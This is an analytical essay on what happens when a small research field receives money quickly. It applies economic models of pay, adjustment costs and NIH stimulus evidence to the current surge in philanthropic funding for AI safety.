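# What happens when a small research field receives a great deal of money quickly: history, evidence and the case of AI safety

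## What a funding wave is, and the one reaching AI safety

A funding wave occurs when a research field's money grows much faster than its supply of trained people and organisations. Governments have caused several. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, and American physics relied on fast-growing federal budgets from the Second World War until the late 1960s. Private donors can also cause a wave in a small field, where one rich family may supply most of the money. AI safety research is now going through a funding wave. Its largest philanthropic funder expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024, and far larger sums may follow from shares in two AI companies.

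A research field can't put a large sum of money to use immediately, because researchers take years to train and a new laboratory needs a director and a plan before it can use a large grant. Economists and funders use the term "absorptive capacity" for the most money a field can spend in a given period before the value of each extra dollar falls below the minimum a funder will accept. Two funders with different minimums may disagree about whether a field has reached its capacity even if they agree on every fact about it. Capacity can also grow over time. A field that can use $300 million well this year might use $1 billion well three years from now, after it has trained more people.

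The idea is nearly useless without *b*, because some institutions can take in any sum. *The Absorption Problem* (Allardice, 2026) gives the example of a museum endowment. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. He argues that the gap between what a cause can take in and what extra money will achieve often widens as the sums grow.

A field's capacity can be low because it lacks people, organisations able to employ and manage them, or good ideas, meaning projects that someone knows how to carry out and that would be worth their cost. Higher pay and training programmes bring in people after a delay, but they do little for a field whose organisations cannot grow. GiveDirectly, for example, needs one to two years to open in a new country, however much cash it holds, because it must win official approval and find a director whom both the government and the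 recipients trust. Hiring also doesn't help where worthwhile projects have run out. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, spends roughly $100–150 million a year, and Allardice attributes this limit to the number of places where bednets help, the seasons in which malaria spreads and the slow work of supervising each distribution. These shortages look much alike to a funder, since each leaves money unspent and too few proposals worth backing.

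### The size of the field

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Technical work includes testing what AI models can do, working out how they compute their answers, and training and containing them so that they behave acceptably. Non-technical work covers policy, law and governance. Teams inside AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do much of the technical work. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do the rest. Companies pay for their own teams, so philanthropy matters most to nonprofits, some university work and programmes that train newcomers.

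Nobody knows exactly how many people work on AI safety. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents for 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance and policy. The same page cites a much higher estimate of "several thousand people" from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Most of the gap seems to come from different definitions. The lower count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and it probably misses academics and company staff who work on the subject part-time. The higher figure covers all major AI risks, and as Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) notes, not all of those people work on the risk that AI systems will seek power.

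The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. *Safety Research & Resources* puts growth at 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for governance staff. But the underlying count uses each technical organisation's present staff number for every year since its founding. This inflates the early figures and so probably understates how fast the field has grown.

### From donor to researcher

Money usually passes through several people or organisations before it pays a researcher. The donor may give to a foundation (a charity that holds money and makes grants from it) or hire an adviser to design a giving plan and recommend recipients. A grantmaker finds, judges and recommends individual grants. The grantee, normally an organisation, then hires staff and buys computing time. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.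 Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Two Coefficient Giving grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a decision the couple had in practice delegated.

Many new donors from AI companies also route their giving through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor transfers shares into the account, takes the whole tax deduction at once, and recommends grants from it later. American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year but sets no minimum for a donor-advised fund, and the sponsor earns fees on whatever stays in the account. Fortune (2026) reported that donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out around a quarter of it each year.

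In July 2026, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, debated whether money gets stuck in these accounts. Their public discussion was published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger saw no great problem, since the accounts pay out around 20% a year on average, several times the minimum required of foundations. Reich replied that the industry publishes only averages, so a few donors who empty their accounts quickly can hide others who leave theirs untouched for a lifetime. He expects young, busy AI staff to be tempted to leave their money sitting.

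### The wave so far

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Grantees' spending will rise more slowly than these commitments, because the 2026 total includes grants that will last for several years, such as $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress.

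Other funders are smaller, and their plans differ widely.

| Funder | What it is | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60 million | about $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity that controls the company OpenAI | none | about $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | about $30 million | about $100 million |
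| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | about $20 million |

These are rough numbers, pieced together from websites, announcements and job advertisements. The Longview forecast doubles the growth in its published total over the first half of 2026, and Macroscopic's may include money for other causes. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other's programmes, so adding up the columns does not give a reliable total.

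Even so, funding is growing much faster than the number of people in the field, which is what defines a funding wave. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by 109% in 2025 and, if they reach $1 billion, will rise by at least another 185% in 2026. The number of people in the field was growing by perhaps 25% a year, and even doubling that rate to allow for faults in the count would leave it far below the growth in funding. Coefficient Giving also reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact. Its account is partly meant to recruit staff, so it should be read with some caution, but a funder has little to gain from advertising that it is short of grantmakers.

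### The money that may follow

The much bigger sums in the news can include money that won't be spent for years. A donor can pledge shares years before anyone can sell them. After the sale, the cash may sit in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, and a grantee may take years to spend it even after a funder has committed it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, and the shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The change in share price alone raised the pledge's value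 to about $150 billion when trading opened, then lowered it to about $119 billion by the end of the next day.

Very little of this wealth is cash yet. Companies that go public normally impose a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell their shares, to prevent heavy selling from driving down the price. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November proposed an offering of 825 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), while insiders hold billions more shares under restriction. Pollard reports that many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. When employees do give, the company adds shares of its own. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that the company matched early employees' gifts three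 to one and that, by its own account, roughly half of its staff take part in donation matching.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), dated 18 October, Anthropic itself also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, so the 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it.

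A foundation's grants can be far smaller than its holdings, as the OpenAI Foundation's are. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in the company, $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants in 2025 totalled about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held. At the July discussion Reich said that the foundation had promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. That would be a very large increase, but still only about 0.6% of its holdings.

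Most of this money is not reserved for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's three programmes are life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Only AI resilience overlaps with the field, and it also includes other work. Anthropic's announcement says the company's own safety research will stay in-house, and it gives the effects of AI on jobs as an example of what the new fund might address. Founders and employees can give to whatever they like, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are already seeking their donations. The value of the pledges also depends on the share prices of companies whose products the field studies, which raises problems of independence as well as of size.

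### How large a wave?

The best-known estimate of the yearly flow comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay of 19 May by Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She adds up three pools at the valuations of that month:

- the OpenAI Foundation: 26% of $850 billion, or about $220 billion
- Anthropic's founders: 80% of a 13% holding in a $900 billion company, or about $90 billion
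- Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion, mostly in donor-advised funds

The total is $370 billion, and if the owners want to spend 10% of it a year, that is $37 billion annually. Ransohoff reaches nearly $100 billion a year by assuming that both companies double in value and that worried donors raise the rate to 15%. For comparison, Americans give about $600 billion a year to all charities. She calls her estimate napkin math and says it measures intended spending rather than forecasting actual spending.

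Some of her inputs have already changed. Anthropic's valuation at listing was two thirds higher than the one she used, but the founders' pledge had grown by only about a quarter, because their joint holding, as implied by the $112 billion pledge, is about 9% rather than 13%.

The 10% annual rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Allardice counters that the very rich have historically given about 1.2% of their assets a year, which would be $4.4 billion a year from the same $370 billion. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, agrees with him. It quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could find virtually no major billionaires except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently spent 10% or more of their fortunes a year. *What if the third wave is a puddle* (2026) notes that charities made similar plans around money expected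 from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that very little of it arrived.

The two rates measure somewhat different things. Allardice's is the share of their total wealth that rich people give away. Ransohoff applies hers to wealth already promised or given to charity, over half of which belongs to a foundation that cannot spend it on private luxuries. Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become a private foundation in law. The 5% rule would then require it to pay out about $8 billion a year on its 2025 holdings alone, nearly twice what the 1.2% rate gives for all three pools together. For the founders, the historical rate may be the better guide, since a promise to give away 80% of a fortune sets no deadline. Berger thinks that 10% "is not a crazy assumption" but that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than any single figure suggests, which seems about right.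 Allardice expects giving to run well above the historical rate, even though he doubts the larger totals.

Even the low estimate is a lot of money for a field as small as AI safety. If donors give only 1.2% a year and a quarter of that goes to AI safety, a share chosen for illustration, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. At Ransohoff's $37 billion, a 3% share would provide the same amount.

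## Why growing fast costs more than growing slowly

Just over half of a typical research budget is spent on people. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) calculate for the US Congressional Budget Office that 54% of federal spending on non-military research and development goes on labour. When a budget grows quickly, employers therefore bid up the pay of people who already have the right training, and the budget also has to cover the disruption of hiring many people at once.

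### Pay and headcount

Spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay. The economist Paul Romer begins with the extreme case in which the number is fixed. A laboratory can then hire a scientist only by taking one from another laboratory, so all the new money goes into higher pay and the country does no more research than before. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001), Romer argued that American policy had risked this result for twenty years by subsidising demand for scientists without asking whether supply would respond.

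The supply of researchers usually responds somewhat to pay. Its elasticity, *e*, is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when their pay rises by one per cent. If pay rises by a factor of *p*, headcount rises by a factor of *p*^*e* and total spending by *p*^(1+*e*). Doubling the budget therefore multiplies headcount by 2^(*e*/(1+*e*)) and pay by 2^(1/(1+*e*)).

| Supply elasticity | Extra people from a doubled budget | Rise in pay |
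|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 0.14 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

A low elasticity makes growth expensive because the raise that attracts new researchers also goes to those who would have stayed at the old rate. At an elasticity of 0.5, adding one researcher costs a field three times that researcher's pay, including everyone else's raises. Headcount grows a little more when part of the budget goes to equipment. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of equipment at an unchanged price, and labour starts at 54% of the budget, doubling the budget at the same elasticity brings in 36% more people, compared with 26% if the whole budget goes to pay.

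Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American data by comparing the pay of scientific staff, as recorded in a large government household survey, with changes in federal R&D spending. Romer quotes his estimates that the military build-up of 1980–84, when federal R&D rose by 11% as a share of national income, raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30–50% too high because they include spending on raises as if it paid for more research.

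The pattern across occupations counts against the explanation that a general boom lifted pay and budgets together. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which gives the period of the data as 1968 to 1994, pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the military wanted, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such rise. The article also says most of the money went into salaries, a stronger claim than Goolsbee's own phrase, "a significant fraction".

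Employers outside the programme lose as well. A computer manufacturer with no federal contract still has to match what military contractors pay electrical engineers, so it can afford less research of its own. In a small field, any organisation that a new funder does not fund would be in the same position.

The spending can still be worthwhile. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates returns of 140–210% on American non-military government R&D since the Second World War. The estimate is based on the sums Congress appropriated, so it should already allow for much of what went into raises. Moreover, Goolsbee found the largest effects in occupations tied to defence.

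More recent estimates of the elasticity are low. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, used American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to follow inventors between research fields. When the market value of a field's patents rose by 1%, the number of inventors working in it rose by 0.14%. The response fell from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterwards, which they think may reflect growing specialisation. Over ten-year periods it was larger, between 0.12% and 0.3%, because students have time to choose a different subject. These estimates use patent value as a stand-in for pay, so if a 1% rise in patent value raises an inventor's income by less than 1%, the response to pay is stronger than these figures. The estimates also vary widely between fields, and the one for electronic circuitry is 2.27.

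Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for AI safety. It could be fairly high, since the field is small and can recruit from a much larger population of software engineers and machine learning researchers. But AI companies want the same people and can pay them more than a charity can.

### Paying for training instead

Romer proposed subsidising the supply of scientists directly. He doubted that higher pay alone would bring more students into science, partly because they had little idea what scientists earned. His research assistant asked sixty leading graduate departments in science and engineering for their graduates' salaries, and none supplied them. Seven of ten business schools supplied theirs in their first reply.

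Universities also had reasons to keep science classes small. They employed professors in every subject and couldn't easily move posts between departments, so it suited them to let hard courses and low grades discourage students. Among white American students, 12% planned to major in natural science when they arrived, but only 8% of graduates took degrees in it. For engineering, the figures were 9% and 5%. Foreign students responded much more strongly when places opened up. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded each year to non-citizens doubled to 9,000, while the number awarded to Americans grew from about 8,000 to 10,000.

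Romer proposed paying universities roughly $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate, which would come to $1 billion a year for 100,000 more graduates. He also proposed three-year fellowships of $20,000 a year that students could take to any graduate programme they chose. He recognised that universities might relabel existing degrees as science degrees or lower their standards, and suggested national examinations as a check.

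Romer also noted that research grants pay for graduate students because laboratories need their labour, whether or not jobs await them. From the early 1980s to 1995, the number of recent science and engineering PhDs working in American academic institutions grew from about 17,000 to 23,000, while the number with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500. Romer therefore wanted training that also led to work outside universities. The equivalent danger for a field that receives a lot of money quickly is training many junior researchers for organisations that have nobody to lead them.

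The supply of researchers also takes years to respond. Campbell and colleagues know of only one study that measures how federal R&D money changes the total number of American researchers, a later version of the work by Fieldhouse and Mertens. The increase in researchers peaks about five years after the appropriation and disappears by about the tenth. The extra spending faded at around the same time, so the result doesn't show whether a lasting increase in funding would have kept the additional researchers.

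### The price of speed

Fast growth would cost more even if pay never changed. Someone has to find the new people, interview them, train them and correct their early mistakes. Economists call the extra cost of growing at a given speed an adjustment cost, and commonly assume it rises with the square of the speed.

Suppose that hiring *n* people in a year costs (*c*/2)*n*² on top of their pay, where *c* determines how quickly the cost per hire rises with the number hired. If *c* is $100, a figure chosen for illustration, hiring 400 people in a year costs $8 million, or $20,000 each, and hiring 1,000 costs $50 million, or $50,000 each. Growing a field from 1,000 to 3,000 people in equal yearly steps then incurs adjustment costs of $40 million over five years, or $100 million over two, which is 2.5 times as much. The ratio is the same for any *c*.

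The conclusion holds for any convex cost, meaning one that rises more than in proportion to speed, and the square is just a convenient example. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen make this point in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), and add that empirical studies find adjustment costs to be substantial in R&D compared with other kinds of investment. Some hiring costs are not convex. A recruiter who charges a flat fee per person costs the same per hire at any speed, and the fixed expense of running an annual application round favours a few large intakes over many small ones. Hiring quickly costs more per person when it depends on something that is limited within the year, such as the time of good interviewers.

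Research has another source of convexity, unrelated to staffing. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered a problem with many possible solutions, any of which might fail. In one case, there are ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. Suppose each costs $1 million and takes one period. Trying all ten gives an 89% chance that at least one works, whether they are tried together or in turn, but a funder who tries them one at a time can stop at the first success.

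| Approaches tried at once | Most periods needed | Expected periods | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | $10.0 million |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | $6.6 million |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | $5.0 million |
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | $4.5 million |

Spreading the work over two periods instead of one saves $3.4 million, while stretching it from five periods to ten saves only about $0.5 million. Most of the saving therefore comes from not doing everything at once. Making attempts in sequence also lets researchers learn as they go, since an early failure can help them choose the next attempt.

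Scherer conceded that working faster might sometimes lower costs, because teams working side by side exchange ideas and can share specialised equipment. He thought these gains were usually too small to offset the extra cost of speed. He also suspected that a single organisation running many attempts at once would keep them all close to the approach its leaders favoured and leave out unconventional ideas.

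### Management and experience

The economist Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) gives the classic account of why organisations find it hard to grow quickly. A firm can hire a capable manager from outside, but not one who already knows its people and how they work together. Newcomers learn this from experienced colleagues, who also have to plan the expansion and keep existing work going. The number of experienced managers therefore limits how fast a firm can grow at any given time, but not how large it can eventually become, because newcomers can later teach others.

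Fast growth strains a field by raising its share of inexperienced staff. If nobody leaves and staff numbers grow at a yearly rate *g*, the share of staff with less than two years' experience is 1 − 1/(1+*g*)².

| Yearly growth | Staff with under two years' experience | Newcomers per experienced person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 36% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 75% | 3.0 |

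If each experienced person can properly look after only one newcomer, growth can't go much above 41% a year. AI safety has been growing at perhaps 25%, which would be manageable by this measure, but individual organisations may grow much faster than the field. Departures make growth harder to manage because replacements are new too. Hiring from neighbouring fields makes it easier, although these recruits still have to learn how their new colleagues work.

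The same problem affects things that no one can sell. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that a firm cannot buy a reputation for quality or the trust of its customers, and has to build them up over time. A firm can change its spending immediately, but its knowledge and others' trust in it change only gradually. Dierickx and Cool call the losses from hurrying this process "time compression diseconomies". Students on a one-year business degree may learn less than those on a two-year degree, even if the school doubles every other input. They argue that doubling the rate of research spending for half as long likewise adds less to a firm's knowledge than keeping the original rate for the full period.

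They also argue that accumulation is often easier for those who already have a lot. A company with a strong research record is better placed to make the next discovery, and a newcomer may need to reach some minimum size before it makes much progress. If the same holds for research fields, growing at a given percentage rate hurts a small field more than a large one.

The best large test of this idea comes from a distant industry, and it found a much smaller penalty for speed than theorists expected. *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (2019) examined 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. About 88% of them would have cost less if the companies had gone faster, and on average a firm could have saved $6.3 million by finishing one month sooner. The result may not carry over to research groups, because a company can buy most of what it needs to build a drilling platform. But it does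 show that going slowly also costs money, since a company pays rent and salaries for longer. A funder would therefore want to know whether a field is close to the speed beyond which going faster raises costs.

### When growth slows

Hiring can collapse without any cut to the budget. Economists developed the accelerator model to explain swings in business investment. It starts from the fact that firms buy machines mainly when they want more of them, so investment depends on how fast demand is growing rather than how high it is. Freeman and Van Reenen apply the model to research, with government funding in place of demand and newly hired researchers in place of new machines.

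Consider a field whose budget, at constant pay, can support the following numbers of researchers.

| Year | Researchers supported | Additional posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 400 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 0 |

The field starts creating fewer new posts in year 3, when budget growth slows, even though the budget never falls. Even if 5% of researchers leave each year and are all replaced, vacancies drop from 465 in year 2 to 105 in year 5. Students who chose the subject in year 2, when jobs were plentiful, may finish their training when there are few left. Freeman and Van Reenen blame this mechanism for much of what happened to young biomedical researchers after the US doubled its medical research budget.

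A budget that grows too far and then has to be cut is worse. Suppose the field in the earlier hiring example grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 in two years, then shrinks to 2,000 over the next two, and that cutting a post costs as much as filling one. If *c* is $100, its adjustment costs are $125 million. Growing steadily to 2,000 over the same four years would cost $12.5 million. The field that overshoots gets more research done along the way, but it pays ten times as much in adjustment costs to end at the same size. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) recommend choosing a sustainable level of spending and moving to it smoothly, with reserve funds to support laboratories through a slowdown.

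### When speed is worth paying for

In all of these models, going faster costs more, but a funder may have good reason to spend the extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen allow that sharp increases are sometimes better than steady growth. Scherer argued more generally that a funder should speed up until the gain from finishing one period earlier equals the cost of doing so. In the example with ten approaches, trying them all at once costs $5.5 million more on average than trying them one at a time. It would still be the better of the two choices if each period saved were worth more than about $2.2 million.

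A deadline has a similar effect. The field in the earlier example can grow from 1,000 people to 3,000 in either two years or five. If recruits start work at the beginning of each year, the fast plan produces 9,000 additional researcher-years by the end of year 5 and the slow plan produces 6,000. Without a deadline, the slow plan can make up the difference by running for another year and a half, and it saves $60 million in adjustment costs. If the work is useless after year 5, the slow plan can't make up those 3,000 researcher-years. The fast plan is then better whenever a researcher-year is worth at least $20,000 more than it costs in pay and other running expenses.

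A third plan is to hire heavily at first and then taper off. This makes sense under a deadline, because the earliest recruits have the most time to work and so are the most valuable.

| Plan | Hires in each year | Adjustment cost | Extra researcher-years by the end of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1,000; 1,000 | $100 million | 9,000 |
| Tapering | 667; 533; 400; 267; 133 | $49 million | 7,333 |
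| Five equal years | 400 each year | $40 million | 6,000 |

The two-year plan produces more work than equal hiring but also costs more. Tapering produces 44% of that extra work for about 15% of the extra cost. A funder who believes in a deadline might therefore want to move faster than the smooth path without doubling the field at once.

A very close deadline weakens the argument for speed, because recruits have less time to repay the cost of hiring them. If the work must finish by the end of year 3, the fast plan is justified only if a researcher-year is worth about $29,000 more than its running cost. If it must finish by the end of year 2, the figure is about $47,000. The true thresholds are higher if beginners produce little at first or take up much of their supervisors' time.

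Hiring trained people from outside the field makes fast growth cheaper. If recruits who already know most of the work bring *c* down from $100 to $40, growing in two years costs $40 million, the same as growing in five years did before. But the field may soon hire everyone who was ready to move, and then it has to raise its offers or start training people.

Theory can't determine which plan is right for a particular field. If *c* is $1,000 rather than $100, the threshold under the five-year deadline rises from $20,000 to $200,000 per researcher-year, enough to reverse many decisions, and nobody seems to have measured *c* for AI safety. The elasticity of supply is nearly as uncertain. Estimates for other occupations range from 0.07 for recent inventors to 0.74 in a survey, cited by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, that asked undergraduates how expected earnings would affect their choice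 of career. Donors to AI safety also disagree about whether there is a deadline and when it falls. Studying sudden budget increases elsewhere avoids some of these uncertainties, because economists can count what the additional money produced without knowing *c*.

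## What the extra grants produce: evidence from sudden budget increases

Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War, later warned Congress that enough money would inevitably end up supporting trivial and mediocre science. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on medical funding, dates the remark to 1963. Bush's warning concerns marginal grants, which a funder makes only because its budget has grown. Outsiders can rarely test it, because they can't tell which grants a funder would have refused with less money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is an exception, because it ranks applications before it knows how many it can afford.

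### The payline and the 2009 stimulus

NIH has 27 institutes and centres, many of them devoted to a disease or an organ. Outside scientists grade each application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and NIH often converts the score to a percentile, so that an application at the 10th percentile ranks above about 90% of its competitors. A council at the institute then reviews the scores. Until recently, about half of the institutes also set a payline, a cutoff score or percentile that depended on how much money was left after commitments to existing grants. These institutes normally funded applications on the better side of the line and refused the others, with some exceptions both ways. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026, after the studies below took place.

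In February 2009, Congress passed a stimulus act that gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of its normal budget of $25–30 billion a year. By NIH's count, $1.73 billion of this money paid for 4,497 applications that it had already reviewed and could not otherwise have funded.

This was a natural experiment, an accident that sorts similar cases into groups much as a researcher would have done on purpose. The applicants had written their proposals before anyone knew about the money. Congress was trying to create jobs, not responding to new opportunities in medical research that would have made the extra grants unusually good. And because NIH had already chosen the grants it preferred, the stimulus grants show what it funded next.

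They were not simply the next in rank order, however. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) offered stimulus money to applications between the 15.1 and 25th percentiles, but only if the projects could achieve a lot with a two-year grant. For early-career scientists, it extended the range to the 35th percentile and promised to pay for the later years from its ordinary budget.

### Grants just below the line

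Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, followed this institute's new R01 grants from the 2009 budget year. The R01 is NIH's standard award for a research project. They compared 458 grants that had met the payline with 165 that the institute funded only because of the stimulus. Their measure of citation impact weights each paper by how often other scientists cited it, adjusted for its subject, type and year.

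| | Payline grants | Stimulus grants |
|---|---|---|
| Median funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median length | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Papers per grant by May 2014 (mean) | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Citation impact per grant (approximate) | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Citation impact per $1 million (median) | 2.03 | 2.15 |

A stimulus grant produced about 40% less citation impact than a payline grant but cost 45% less, so impact per dollar was about the same. The per-grant impact figures are rough because they were calculated by multiplying two medians. The per-dollar comparison is more useful to a funder deciding how much to spend, but it may slightly favor the stimulus grants, because many payline grants had only just ended by May 2014 and their last papers had not yet been published.

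A much larger study, Park, Lee and Kim's *Project Selection in NIH* (2014), found a modest drop in quality. It compared 2,790 stimulus projects from across NIH with 9,866 regular ones that had answered the same calls for proposals, judging each project by its most-cited paper. The stimulus projects scored 9.9% lower per project and 13.8% lower per dollar. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5%, a sizeable gap given that only 7% of regular projects with any papers did so. They produced about 9% fewer papers per dollar, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker, and were no more likely to produce no papers.

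Some of the regular projects had a head start, so Park and colleagues repeated the comparison for projects that began between May and September 2009. The gap in citations widened to 14–19%. The gap nearly disappeared when they adjusted for team size, past grants and the institution's record, which they take as a sign that NIH uses such features to pick good projects. It would be odd for a funder to adjust for those features when asking how good the extra grants were. The measure of team size is also suspect, because it counts everyone named on a project's papers, so a project that publishes more will tend to have a larger "team".

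The stimulus added 28% to the number of projects in these calls. If the extra projects were 9.9% worse than the rest, the average across all projects fell by only about 2%.

The two studies are probably compatible, even though Park and colleagues found the gap mainly among R01 grants, the kind that Danthi and colleagues studied. Impact per $1 million varied widely within each group of heart and lung grants, with the middle half of the stimulus grants ranging from 0.73 to 4.68. With 165 stimulus grants, the margin of error is roughly 25% either way, too wide to rule out a 14% deficit. The institute had also picked applications that suited a short grant, and a measure that adds up all of a grant's papers may miss a shortage of outstanding ones.

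A third comparison includes too few stimulus-funded firms to be conclusive. Researchers at Rutgers University and the University of Connecticut compared NIH's first-stage awards to small businesses, 19 funded by the stimulus and 479 by the regular budget. Conor Gowder, summarising the work for the American nonprofit SSTI, reports that the regular firms did about as well as the stimulus firms or slightly better on most measures, and suggests that the result would support nearly doubling the programme. But two of the 19 stimulus firms (11%) later raised venture capital, against 17% of the regular firms, and one more would have closed most of that gap.

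### Further down the list

Quality may hold up near the payline because reviewers can't rank good applications precisely. Sampat describes a study by Li and Agha (2015) in which better scores predicted more papers, more highly cited papers and more patents, even among applicants of similar standing. When Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data, scores were much less predictive within the narrow range where recent paylines have fallen. The evidence on heart grants shows a similar pattern. In *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014) report that their earlier study found no link between percentile ranking and citations. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, which covered 6,873 grants from three decades, found a modest link.

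A bigger expansion would reach applications that reviewers can tell apart. One study looks further down the ranking, though only among grants that NIH funded. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes how he, Azoulay, Li and Sampat identified the 40% of grants with the lowest priority between 1980 and 2007 and searched the patents of new drugs for citations to research from those grants. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 51.4% of the 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023 had patents citing research from at least one of them.

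That figure is weak evidence on whether low-priority grants are as good as the rest. Only 59.4% of the drugs cited any NIH research, so nearly nine in ten of those cited some from the low-priority group. If 40% of all NIH papers came from this group, a drug that cited just four NIH papers at random would have an 87% chance of including one. Two other results are more informative. Forty drugs had patents that directly acknowledged NIH money, and 14 of them (35%) acknowledged a low-priority grant, close to the 40% expected if priority made no difference. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* adds that the drugs linked to low-priority grants were no less valuable than the others. Fourteen drugs is not many, but these results show no sign of a steep fall in quality.

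### Would the research have happened anyway?

All of these studies count the papers or patents that acknowledge a grant as that grant's output. Some of that work would have appeared without the grant, and *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* notes that scientists often hold several grants at once, which makes it hard to tell which grant paid for which work.

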